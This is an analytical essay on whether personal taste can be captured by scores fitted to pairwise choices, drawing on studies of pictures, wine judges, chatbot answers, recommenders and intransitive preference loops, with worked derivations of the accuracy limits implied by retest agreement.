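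The anchoring experiments suggest a third case, in which an early answer influences all the later ones. Random-utility models usually treat the random part of each choice as independent, so that errors cancel out over a long session, but the effect of a shared starting point doesn't cancel out. If the first few pairs happen to draw her attention to colour, and she keeps judging by colour, a thousand more choices will give a precise record of a standard she might not have used had she begun with different pairs. On the stable-scale view, the opening pairs shouldn't matter, but if the question partly makes the preference, two sessions that open with different pairs could produce different scores for the same pictures, even if neither contained a loop.

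## The view that taste is real but one score from pairs is the wrong form for it

On this view, the woman ranking pictures has a real taste, but it is a mistake to reduce it to one number per picture. Even if her taste is lasting, she pays attention throughout, and she would give the same answers next week, her clicks leave out most of what she could tell a friend about the harbour and the portrait. A click records which picture she chose, but not why she chose it, how strongly she preferred it, or whether she would want either one on her wall.

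### The same clicks for different reasons

Say she and her brother each compare three pairs of pictures: a foggy harbour with a crowded market at noon, a misty field with a packed beach, and an empty street at dusk with a sunlit football crowd. Both pick the first picture in each pair, she because she likes soft light and he because he likes pictures without people. Then they see a foggy station full of commuters beside an empty desert at midday. She picks the station and he picks the desert. Their earlier choices were identical, so a model given only those choices has to make the same prediction for both.

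Recommender systems can make this mistake with real customers. *Collaborative filtering* recommends what people with similar records have liked. *Are Features Equally Representative?* (2015) imagines two customers who love the same two products, both anti-allergy and rose-scented. One loves them because they are anti-allergy, and the other because they smell of roses. The rose lover also loves a rose-scented sun lotion, so the system recommends it to the allergy sufferer, who would have preferred an orange-scented anti-allergy product.

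One well-chosen pair, the station and the desert, separates the woman from her brother, so a defender of pairwise choice can fairly reply that it should have been among the first pairs. But to choose it, somebody has to suspect that light and people are the features to separate, and pictures differ in hundreds of ways at once. The woman could have said "I like soft light" in a couple of seconds, while each choice gives at most a yes or no. If a taste consisted of ten separate likes, each present or absent, there would be 1,024 possible tastes, and telling them apart would take at least ten perfectly designed pairs.

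Better pairs don't reveal whether she likes anything she has seen. A system can pick the best of four pictures without knowing whether she likes any of them, but it needs to know this to decide whether to show her any at all. Goree and colleagues recovered some of this information by letting people answer that they enjoyed both photographs or neither.

### Choosing by elimination

In *Elimination by aspects* (1972), the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a model in which a person chooses by ruling out options for specific reasons. Each option is a set of aspects, such as fog, a boat or a human face, and each aspect has a weight for the person choosing. She ignores any aspect that all the options share, because it can't help her decide. One of the remaining aspects comes to her attention, with a probability proportional to its weight, and she drops every option that lacks it. She repeats this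 until one option remains. A glossary entry, also called *Elimination by aspects*, describes a simpler version with a fixed order, in which a traveller rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then those far from the beach, then those with poor reviews.

With two options, Tversky's rule reduces to

P(A over B) = (weight of what only A has) / (weight of what only A has + weight of what only B has)

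If A and B share no aspects, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and an item's worth is the total weight of its aspects. The two models differ when items share aspects.

If the harbour and the portrait have no aspects in common, and each one's aspects have a total weight of 10, she picks each half the time. The Bradley–Terry model correctly gives them equal scores. A second version of the harbour is identical except for an added gull, which she likes a little (a weight of 1). The gull version beats the portrait 11 times in 21, or 52% of the time. It beats the original harbour every time, because the gull is the only difference between them.

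No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three results. If the gull version does only slightly better than the original against the portrait, the model predicts that it will beat the original only about 52% of the time. Suppose the three results come from equal numbers of choices. The best-fitting scores then put the gull version well above the portrait and the original harbour well below it, so the model predicts that the original will beat the portrait 33% of the time. It predicted 50% before the gull version was added, and her choices between those two pictures haven't changed. More choices in the same proportions would not correct the prediction.

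The near-copy also causes trouble when she sees all three pictures together. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model calculates each picture's share of choices by dividing its worth by the total. If the portrait and the original harbour each have a worth of 10 and the gull version has 11, adding the gull version reduces the portrait's share from 50% to 32%. Under elimination by aspects, the portrait's share falls only to 48%, because the gull version takes nearly all its choices from the other harbour. The extended model assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that a new option doesn't change the ratio in which people choose between the old ones. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews how well people's choices obey this and other consistency principles, and argues that many of the violations are related to one another.

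Overlap matters more for some kinds of items than for others. Kattner and Gast needed elimination by aspects for the faces but not for the paintings, although works by the same painter presumably had a lot in common. This suggests that overlap is not always a fatal problem. It is probably more serious for an image generator, which can return four versions of the same harbour for one request.

Tversky's model also has too many weights to estimate from one person's choices. It can have a weight for every group of items that might share an aspect the others lack, and twenty pictures have more than a million such groups. The analyst therefore has to guess in advance which aspects matter, as Kattner and Gast did with the sex of the faces. Some other models go further than Tversky's and allow a person's usual choices to form a loop.

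### What ratings add

A mark out of ten at least shows whether she liked the picture, but marks suffer from the "rubber yardstick" problem and may take longer to give. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), people took an average of 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one.

This result comes from five of the seven participants, because the researchers removed those who kept giving the same response. They say that disengagement was 50% lower for comparisons, but that means one person in seven instead of two. The speeds may not carry over to other studies either, since Kattner and Gast's participants needed only about three seconds per answer.

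Time per item also overstates the advantage of comparisons, because a single comparison gives less information than a rating. Putting ten paintings in a complete order takes at least 22 comparisons, even when the pairs are chosen as efficiently as possible. At the speed Bethi and colleagues measured, that is nearly four minutes. Ten ratings take four and a half, and they produce an order (apart from ties) as well as some indication of which paintings the person dislikes. The advantage also shrinks in the researchers' estimates for a thousand paintings. They expect five ratings per painting to take 38 hours, five comparisons per painting to take 15, and ten comparisons per painting to take 30.

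Their models predicted individuals' ratings weakly, whether trained on ratings or on pairs. They used an existing set of 477 paintings that five people had rated for beauty and liking, and made artificial pairs by checking which of two paintings had the higher rating. The pairs in this part of the study therefore record only which rating was higher, not choices people actually made. A network trained on about 140 of one person's ratings predicted her other ratings with correlations of 0.26 to 0.40, depending on the kind of painting and the question. Networks trained on artificial pairs mostly did somewhat worse. Predictions of the five people's average ratings were much better, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67.

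The average rating from the other four people was nearly as useful for predicting someone's ratings as her own past ratings, and it was more useful for predicting how beautiful she would find representational paintings. Bethi and colleagues attribute this to noisy ratings and too little data per person. Both explanations are plausible, and both problems would remain if people gave marks instead of choosing between pairs.

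Film ratings provide better evidence that numbers contain extra information. In 2023 and 2024, the website MovieLens asked its members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 551 of these guesses, from 277 members, with the ratings the same people gave at least a day later. The guesses correlated with the ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for the stronger recommenders the researchers trained.

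But when the task was to say which of two films a member would rate higher, the members' guesses were right 72% of the time and the trained recommenders' 64% to 67%, a gap that could be due to chance. Members were better than the recommenders at predicting how much they would like a film, but perhaps no better at predicting which of two they would like more. That is roughly what one would expect if choices preserve the order of someone's likes but not how much they like each thing. Members might also have rated films to match their earlier guesses. To check, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years before and then reported as unseen. The guesses still had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings, though the recommenders did as well or better on these films.

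### Asking for words

Neither a choice nor a rating shows why a person prefers something. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, warned that the numbers in most preference models may not match the way people think about their own preferences. Until recently this warning was hard to act on, because a computer could do little with a statement like "I like soft light", but language models have made it practical to ask people for their reasons.

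Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared free-form text profiles of people's preferences with the usual table of who interacted with which item. Predictions from text were much better than those from collaborative filtering when the system had little history for a person, and stayed competitive as the history grew. Most of the useful information survived when a language model reduced the text to a small table of features. Simple combinations of text, features and history did best, so the text and the history each held information that the other lacked. *Textual User Taste* (2026), about a recommender in commercial use, also treats written profiles and behavioural data as complementary. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most earlier studies found that recommenders using text profiles were about as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes better.

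In these comparisons, the language model's success could come from its training on the items, with the person's words adding little. A collaborative filter uses only data on who chose each item, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about a great many films and books. A fairer test would give the same language model a person's record with and without her words.

Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, come close to this view. Language models predicted a user's ratings better when given her reviews, about as well as a standard form of collaborative filtering. Reviews of particular items helped more than general descriptions of what she liked. That fits the station and desert example, where "soft light in the harbour picture" is more useful than "I like atmospheric images". In Every's *Has AI Gotten Good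 Enough to Predict My Taste?*, a writer reports that a detailed description of his preferences raised one model's accuracy on articles from 52% to 70%. But he is one person, and he based the description on articles he had liked, some of which may also have been in the test.

A language model without such words can do poorly. In *Rushes* (2026), people chose among four options. GPT-5, a model from 2025, predicted 34% of the choices correctly when given the user's history. Always guessing the most popular option was right 36% of the time, and collaborative filtering was right 38% of the time.

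In the ViPer system (Salehi and colleagues, 2024), people comment on what they like or dislike about each of a few images. A language model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked visual features, which then guide an image generator. In *PreferThinker*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to get a similar list without asking for comments. Their model writes a profile of a person's taste from images she liked and disliked, then scores new images against it. The profile covers art style, colour, detail, medium and saturation, the five elements that 100 people most often picked from a list of fifteen.

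Xu and colleagues trained this model on simulated users. They assigned each one a random profile made of those same five elements, then generated images to match. The model can learn to recover a taste that has this form, but its success on simulated users doesn't show that real tastes have it. The scheme can't represent someone who likes harbours because she grew up beside one. The written explanations in the training data raise another doubt, because the language model that produced them was given the correct answer first. It was explaining a choice it hadn't made, much like the shoppers in Hall and Johansson's jam experiment.

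### What giving a reason does to the answer

The choice-blindness experiments are the obvious objection to asking people to explain their choices. If people will fluently defend a picture they rejected, they could also be making up their reasons for the one they chose. They may give whatever reason sounds good, even if it isn't why they liked the picture.

*GenZ* (2025) offers an indirect hint of this from film. When a language model was asked what features might explain which films appeal to the same viewers, it suggested genre, plot, theme and pacing. The features that best matched the rating patterns were more often particular actors and composers, awards, franchises and narrow ranges of years. A viewer asked why she liked a film might well mention the plot too, but the suggestions came from a language model, so the study doesn't show that viewers misreport their reasons.

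Giving reasons can also change the judgement. In a 1991 study by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Those who first analysed their reasons agreed much less with expert tasters than those who simply rated the jams. Disagreeing with experts doesn't make a rating a worse measure of one's own taste, though the study is often taken to show that thinking about reasons makes judgements worse. A 1993 experiment by Wilson, Schooler and others gives better evidence of that, because it compared students' satisfaction with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons chose more humorous posters and fewer art prints than the others. Some weeks later, they were also less satisfied with their choice. They seem to have chosen posters that they could easily think of reasons to like, but liked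 less once they had lived with them.

Questions from a machine could have a similar effect. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model interview people with open-ended questions. The system learned more about people's preferences from their answers than from examples or instructions they wrote unprompted, and participants found the interview less effort. They also said it raised considerations they hadn't thought of. The researchers count this as a benefit, but someone who thinks that questions partly create preferences would say the interview had created some of the preferences it found.

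Whether that is a problem depends on what one means by taste. Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, complains that people in the technology industry now constantly invoke taste without explaining what it is. They treat it as ineffable, yet also as something one person can have more of than another. She contrasts this with nineteenth-century Britain, where the politician William Ewart and his allies thought taste could be taught, and a parliamentary committee's report led to public design schools and museums. A design student who learns to explain why a chair looks clumsy will probably like different chairs afterwards. Her teachers would say her taste had developed, but an experimenter who only wanted to know which chairs she liked would say the lesson had spoiled the measurement. Nguyen is writing about good taste, which is not the same as a person's pattern of liking. Still, a score fitted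 to the student's clicks from before the lesson would treat her old preferences as the ones to satisfy.

If the aim is only to predict what someone will choose, she can make all her choices first and explain some of them afterwards, so that explaining can't affect the choices. The test is whether her explanations improve predictions of the choices she didn't explain. An explanation can pass this test without being true. Suppose she says she likes the harbour because it is calm, but she is really drawn to the soft light. Calm pictures often have soft light, so "calm" will predict many of her choices correctly, but it will fail on the empty desert at midday, which is calm but harshly lit.

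## Whether a person gives the same answer twice

Before testing whether the woman's explanations predict her choices, it is worth measuring how well her earlier choices predict them. If she would pick the portrait over the harbour half the time, no model can predict her next pick better than chance. Her inconsistency therefore limits how accurate any model of her can be, though a perfect model's accuracy would usually be higher than her retest agreement.

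### Three glasses from one bottle

Wine competitions can test whether judges repeat their answers, because an organiser can pour the same wine several times without the judges knowing. Hodgson (2008) analysed tests of this kind, run each year from 2005 to 2008, in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*. Each panel of four expert judges received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle, and 65 to 70 judges took part each year. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored it anywhere from Bronze to Gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

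Matching three times is a hard test, however. A judge who gives a wine its usual medal 80% of the time will give it to all three glasses only about half the time, and a small change in score can change the medal if the wine is near the border between two. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (Bodington, 2017) used a less strict standard on four tastings with hidden repeats. About a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency and two-thirds came within two ranks, which is closer than expected by chance.

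The largest body of data comes from a course for wine assessors in Australia. Over 15 years, 571 people, three-quarters of them winemakers, scored wines out of 20 for overall quality. They knew they were being tested for consistency but not which wines were duplicates. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, distinguished between repeating the same scores and repeating the same order. A judge who gives every wine two more points the second time has changed her scores but kept the wines in the same order. Only the order matters for pairwise choice, and by that measure two-thirds of the judges showed statistically significant reliability with red wines, but only half did with whites. The others may still have been somewhat consistent, since a test with few duplicates can easily miss it.

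Hodgson returned to both sets of judges in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009). He measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. He suggested 0.7 as the standard for an expert, and fewer than 30% of the judges in either study met it.

All these judges were assessing quality, which includes faults and how well a wine represents its style, so their scores may be a poor guide to what they would like to drink. They were tested on how well they repeated their own judgements, whereas Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, used correlations between judges and found that the ratings of about 10% of 54 competition judges were indistinguishable from random ones. A judge with a steady, unusual palate could look random by that method, even though she would be an ideal subject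 for anyone trying to learn personal taste.

### Pictures after two weeks

Pugach and colleagues tested whether people rank pictures by liking the same way twice. They gave 76 people, aged 3 to 99, four sets of eight images: landscape paintings, photographs of the same places, painted portraits, and photographs of the same sitters. Participants ranked each set from least to most favourite, then did so again two weeks later without having been told that they would see the same images. The table gives the average number of places an image moved between the two rankings, and how often people could tell an image they had seen from a similar one they hadn't.

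| Age group | People | Places moved per image | Images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 13 | 2.06 | 76% |
| 7–9 | 9 | 1.20 | 97% |
| 11–16 | 11 | 1.32 | 95% |
| 20–22 | 16 | 1.07 | 94% |
| 30 and over | 12 | 1.21 | 96% |
| Elderly (average 74) | 15 | 1.69 | 76% |
| Random rankings | – | 2.63 | 50% |

Every group was more consistent than chance, and the undergraduates were the most consistent. These results don't support the popular idea that tastes become more fixed with age, but the groups were small, and the elderly participants were Austrian while the rest were American.

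A ranking of eight images can be compared with pairwise choices because it implies an answer for each of 28 pairs. The number of pairs that change order is always between half the total number of places the images move and that total. The undergraduates' images moved 8.6 places in total, so between 4.3 and 8.6 pairs changed order, and retest agreement was between 69% and 85%. It was probably in the upper part of that range, because swapping two neighbours moves two images one place each but reverses only one pair.

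Pugach and colleagues also report an average correlation of only 0.27 between the two rankings, and conclude that the reliability of preferences "falls off rapidly over the scale of days". That correlation is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Across all participants, images moved about 1.4 places, which would ordinarily correspond to a correlation of around 0.6. A correlation of 0.27 would require most of the movement to come from pairs of images swapping places across most of the ranking while the others stayed put. A correlation of 0.6 would also fit better with McManus's rectangle retests and with a 2006 study by Hönekopp, in which students' ratings of facial attractiveness correlated at 0.74 over a week. The movements in the table therefore seem more reliable than the reported correlation.

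People are steadier within a single session. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, had 50 people rate the beauty of 75 photographs on a slider from 1 to 7, then rate them all again. The first ratings accounted for 81% of the variation in the second. The photographs included animals, objects, people and scenes, so some were presumably easy to tell apart in beauty, which makes this an easier test of consistency than eight portraits in similar styles.

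Published figures can also exaggerate stability when researchers exclude inconsistent people. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*, a reanalysis of twins' ratings of scenes, faces and abstract images, the researchers excluded anyone whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5. Excluding them may be sensible in a study of where tastes come from, but the remaining participants will look steadier than people in general.

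### Chatbot answers after three days

Evidence about text is much thinner. Ghafouri and colleagues studied scores rather than choices in the PRISM dataset. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical chatbot exchanges that the same person had scored, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%).

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a retest of actual choices. The main study asked whether people prefer answers that draw on what a chatbot remembers about them. Participants took questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two answers to each, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier responses.

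They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of the comparisons (51 of 75). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had first called it "slightly better".

The sample is too small to show that strong preferences last better than weak ones, though one would expect them to. If the two kinds of preference were equally stable, a gap this wide would appear by chance about one time in six. The overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. That margin assumes 75 independent comparisons, but each person supplied seven or eight of them, so one person with unusually firm or erratic tastes could shift the result noticeably.

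The response options also make the 68% agreement rate an underestimate of people's consistency. All 75 original responses favoured one answer, so choosing "about the same" the second time always counted as disagreement. In the main study, 18% of responses were ties. If 10% of the repeated responses were ties, and people forced to choose would have picked their original answer in half of those cases, agreement would have been 73%.

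### The most that a model could predict

Suppose that a person chooses between the same two answers on many occasions, that each choice is independent of the others, and that she picks her favoured answer with probability q, which is at least one half. She agrees with herself if she picks it twice or fails to pick it twice, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If her agreement with herself is 68%, then q, the probability that she picks her favoured answer on any one occasion, is 0.80, because 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68. A model that always predicts her favoured answer will then be right 80% of the time. This is higher than 68% because a retest compares two choices that can each vary, while scoring the model compares one such choice with a fixed prediction.

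This calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard, but some are much harder than others. In the study by Pombo and colleagues, the difference between a person's two ratings of the same photograph had a standard deviation of 0.91. If this variation follows a bell curve, as Thurstone supposed, a person would pick the better-liked of two photographs 71% of the time when they were half a point apart and 99% of the time when they were two points apart.

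When pairs vary, the best possible accuracy is the average of q over all the pairs. Retest agreement doesn't determine that average, but it does set limits on it. The proof is short if we replace q with m = 2q − 1, which measures how settled a pair is. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a choice she always makes the same way. For each pair,

accuracy = (1 + m) / 2

agreement = (1 + m²) / 2

Since the average agreement is 0.68, the average of m² is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36.

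For the lower limit, m lies between 0 and 1, so squaring it can't make it larger. The average of m is therefore at least 0.36, and the best accuracy is at least (1 + 0.36) / 2 = 68%. It equals 68% only if she always gives the same answer on 36% of pairs and picks either option with equal probability on the other 64%.

The upper limit holds because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The difference between them is the variance, which can't be negative. The average of m is therefore at most the square root of 0.36, or 0.6, so the best accuracy is at most (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 80%. It reaches 80% only if all pairs are equally hard.

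So the best possible accuracy on a fresh choice is between 68% and 80%. It is about 76% if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the gaps between liking scores follow a bell curve centred on zero. The range of 68% to 80% treats the 68% as exact. Allowing for the 11-point margin of error widens it to between 57% and 88%.

Asking a third time would make the estimate of agreement more precise, but it wouldn't show where in the range the answer lies, because the chance of three matching choices also depends only on m². That chance is the same whether all pairs are equally hard or some are settled and the rest are coin tosses. A fourth choice separates the two cases only slightly. All four choices would match on 41% of pairs in the first case and 44% in the second, and telling these apart with any confidence would take more than a thousand pairs, each judged four times.

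The study's reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices in the 291 comparisons where someone had called an answer "much better". The researchers describe this as approaching the retest agreement of 73.9%, but that level of agreement allows a best accuracy of up to 85%, so the model may have had 12 points left to gain. The 73.9% also comes from only 46 comparisons by ten people, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

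A model can score above the upper limit if it is given information about the occasion. For example, if it is told that the woman is in a gloomy mood tonight, and gloom makes her choose fog, it can predict some of the changes in her answers that otherwise look random. A model given only her past choices and the two items can't do this. If such a model scored well above the limit, it was probably tested on easier pairs than the retest used, or had access to some of the answers.

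### What a second answer can't show

These limits depend on the second choice being independent of the first. If she remembers picking the harbour and picks it again to be consistent, her agreement rises and she looks more predictable than she is. If she repeats remembered choices on 20% of pairs and judges the others afresh, overall agreement of 68% means agreement of only 60% on the fresh judgements. The upper limit for those judgements then falls from 80% to 72%.

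To try to measure how memory affects repeated ratings, Pombo and colleagues gave every photograph a person's name, such as Brooke or Fred, and later asked participants to rate the photographs again from the names alone. The original ratings accounted for 2% of the variation in the ratings from memory. The researchers then treated each repeated rating as a mix of memory and fresh impression, giving more weight to whichever was more reliable. Removing the contribution of memory raised the standard deviation of the difference between ratings from 0.91 to 1.00. In their other experiments, memory mattered little with nine or more images but a great deal when people rated a single image repeatedly.

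A name is a poor reminder of a photograph, though. After allowing for guesses, participants could match names to photographs only 39% of the time, and seeing the photograph itself may bring back a rating that the name "Fred" does not. Better evidence comes from earlier studies of people with dementia, described by Pugach and colleagues. These people remembered pictures much less well than healthy people of the same age, but for many kinds of picture they were about as consistent in which ones they liked. Explicit memory can't explain most of that consistency. It might explain more for the ten people who compared chatbot answers, because they each had only a few pairs to remember, all about questions they had once asked.

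Real change has the opposite effect. If the woman always picks the harbour one week and always picks the portrait the next, her agreement across the two weeks is zero, although a model that tracked the change could predict every choice within a week. Smaller changes are harder to spot. If she would give the same answer on 80% of pairs when asked twice in a day, and her preference later reverses on one pair in ten, her agreement across the change will be 74%. Comparing agreement over short and long intervals helps, but memories also fade with time, so a fall in agreement could mean that her taste changed or that she forgot her earlier answers.

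A stable bias is worse, because it can produce excellent agreement. Someone who always picks the longer of two chatbot answers will make the same choice every time, whether she likes long answers or is saving herself the trouble of reading them. In the October study, the two features that best predicted which answer people preferred were more headings and greater length. A retest can't show whether people chose those answers out of taste or habit.

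The wine data raise the same doubt. Gawel and Godden suggest that judges may have scored reds more consistently because they used depth of colour as a sign of quality, and the colour was the same in both glasses. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, describes an experiment in which judges gave New Jersey wines higher ratings when told they came from California. If the judges had repeated the test with the same false labels, their ratings could have been perfectly consistent and still partly reflected the label.

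A retest also fails to detect when someone consistently answers a different question from the one asked, such as the person in Ghafouri and colleagues' example who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Asking her what she thought the word meant would be a better check than showing her the same pair again.

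## Whether inconsistent loops of preference are errors or real

Suppose the woman ranking pictures picks the harbour over the portrait, the portrait over the market, and the market over the harbour. No ranking agrees with all three choices. She may have made one of them by mistake, or her mood may have changed between choices. In either case, a score for each picture could still describe her taste on average or at a given moment. But she may also mean all three choices and repeat them whenever asked. Then no set of scores can describe her taste correctly, however many choices she makes.

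### Loops from slips and moods

Under the Bradley–Terry model, chance alone produces some loops, and more of them when a person likes the pictures about equally. If three pictures have liking scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, the three choices between them will form a loop about 21% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random clicking. With scores of 0, 2 and 4, the rate falls to about 3%.

The number of loops also depends on which choice she gets wrong. In a set of twenty pictures, picking her least favourite over her favourite creates 18 loops, one for each picture in between, while picking the lower of two neighbours in her ranking creates none. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober use a similar example in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) to argue against judging people's consistency by counting loops. The loops in Kattner and Gast's study of paintings could come from a few bad mistakes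 or many small ones.

Changing moods can produce loops without any slips. Say that the woman ranks three pictures ABC from best to worst on a third of occasions, BCA on another third, and CAB on the rest. She prefers A to B in the first and last moods, B to C in the first two, and C to A in the last two. Over many occasions, she will therefore pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, although her order is consistent at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic adviser who always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. Because she teaches in three different buildings, her preferences about where to meet her student seem circular.

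How often such a person produces a loop in one round of three choices depends on how fast her moods change. If each choice comes from a fresh mood, a third of her rounds will contain a loop, more than random clicking produces. If one mood lasts the whole session, no round will contain one, and the loop will appear only when someone combines her choices across sessions.

### Tversky's gamblers and the triangle inequality

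In 1969 Amos Tversky reported that some people's preferences form loops that chance does not explain. He had eight students choose between every pair of five gambles 20 times, mixing in other gambles so that they wouldn't remember their earlier choices. The larger a gamble's prize, the smaller the chance of winning it. Tversky treated a student as preferring whichever gamble the student picked in most of a pair's 20 trials, and some of these preferences formed loops.

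Tversky had selected his eight subjects from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to loops. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected his statistics and found that only one of the violations of consistency was significant. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again supported Tversky's conclusion, but it didn't account for the possibility that people switch between consistent orders.

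That possibility is the main objection of Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober. Since shifting moods can make majorities go in a circle, they ask whether any mixture of consistent orders could have produced a person's choices. For three items the test is simple. A consistent order can make at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" true, because all three together would be a loop. It must also make at least one true, because if all were false there would be a loop in the other direction. A mixture of consistent orders is an average of such cases, so

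1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is called the triangle inequality. In the example with three moods, the sum is exactly 2, the most it allows. If she made each choice 70% of the time instead of two times in three, the sum would be 2.1, and no mixture of moods could account for it. A person's choices can also violate the inequality without any loop in her majority choices. If she picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, the sum is again 2.1 (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3). A mixture of consistent orders would require her to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

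Six of Tversky's eight students fell outside the limits, but only one did so by more than chance would explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 18 unscreened students. Only one student failed the test, and did so on both sets of gambles for money. Nobody failed on the third set, in which the prizes were things like coffees, film rentals and paperbacks.

Those prizes are closer to matters of taste than money is, and they produced far fewer loops. Each student faced 200 groups of three choices per set, where random clicking would give about 50 loops. Students averaged about 22 loops with the money gambles and 5 with the prizes, presumably because the choice is easy for someone who wants films and has no use for forty coffees.

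But passing the test is weak evidence that someone has a consistent order of preference. A student who chose by tossing a coin would have a sum of about 1.5, well inside the limits. One student still passed after making 55 loops on a set of money gambles, slightly more than random choices would give.

### Asking twice in one session

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum thinks the triangle inequality is the wrong test because it allows for changing preferences but not for slips. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021), he imagines someone who always prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on each of those pairs and 30% of the time on X and Z. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is over the limit of 2, so she fails the test despite having one fixed order. He also describes someone whose preferences form a loop in one direction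 a third of the time, a loop in the other direction another third, and a consistent order the rest of the time. This person's sum is 1.67, so he passes even though his preferences are circular two-thirds of the time.

Both examples work because the test uses only how often a person makes each choice, not which choices she makes together. Birnbaum's alternative is to present every pair twice in a short session and assume that her preferences don't change during it. Any reversal within the session is then an error, so an analyst can calculate the error rate from her retest agreement, using the same formula that gave the chance of picking her favoured answer. Agreement of 82%, for example, implies an error rate of 10%. The analyst can then use the error rates to estimate how often she holds each of the six consistent orders and each of the two loops. This true-and-error model allows her preferences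 to change between sessions. To test whether the loops are real, the analyst checks whether the model still fits the data when both loops have a probability of zero.

Repeating the same choices helps distinguish errors from real loops, because a loop caused by error rarely recurs. Suppose the woman always prefers A to B to C, but errs on 10% of choices. She will choose A over B, B over C and C over A in about 8% of rounds, but in both rounds of a session less than 1% of the time. If she really had that looped preference and erred at the same rate, she would show it in both rounds in 53% of sessions.

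Birnbaum applied this to 22 students, who each judged the same pairs of gambles 60 times over 30 very short sessions. Most had consistent preferences, but seven showed significant evidence of real loops at least part of the time, and three of those seven satisfied the triangle inequality. One of the three wavered between several patterns for 21 sessions, then gave the same loop without error in the last eight, which is very hard to explain as slips.

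The gambles had been designed to encourage loops. In one set, a player drew a red, white or blue marble, and the three gambles paid these prizes in dollars:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 27 | 5 | 5 |

Gamble X pays more than gamble Y on two of the three colours, Y pays more than gamble Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Someone who always picks the gamble that pays more on most colours will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. One student's choices formed this loop about 95% of the time.

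The same thing could happen with pictures. Suppose the woman ranks them ABC for light, BCA for composition and CAB for subject. If she decides each choice by whichever feature she happens to notice, she will behave like the person with three moods, and her loops will come and go. If she compares each pair on all three features and picks the picture that wins on most of them, she will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time. Her three rankings are the same in both cases, so whether the loop is real depends on how she combines them.

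How common real loops are seems to depend heavily on the study. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, examined an earlier experiment in which 100 people went through 11 sets of this kind twice. With the set in the table, 26 people gave the same loop both times, and the model estimated that 51% really had it. That estimate deserves little trust, because the model fitted this set badly (a misfit statistic of 156, where about 53 is typical). The loop also ran in the opposite direction to the one that comes from counting colours, and when the 22 students judged the same amounts, the estimate for that direction was 2%. Two other sets in the earlier experiment, with much better fits, gave estimates of 34% and 38%.

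### Fast loops

The economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani look for real loops by examining how long people take to choose. People generally choose quickly when they much prefer one option and slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when they make most of their errors. A loop caused by an error should therefore contain at least one slow choice.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reanalysed two experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, in which people chose between the same gambles many times. It counted a choice as fast if the person's average time for that pair was below their median time across all decisions. Of the loops in people's majority choices, 54% in one experiment and 90% in the other involved only fast choices.

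These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that loops are mostly slips between nearly equal options. Their exact size is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how many of the consistent sets of choices were just as fast. The figures also don't rule out changing moods as an explanation, since someone whose strong preferences change from day to day could make every choice quickly and still have majority choices that form a loop.

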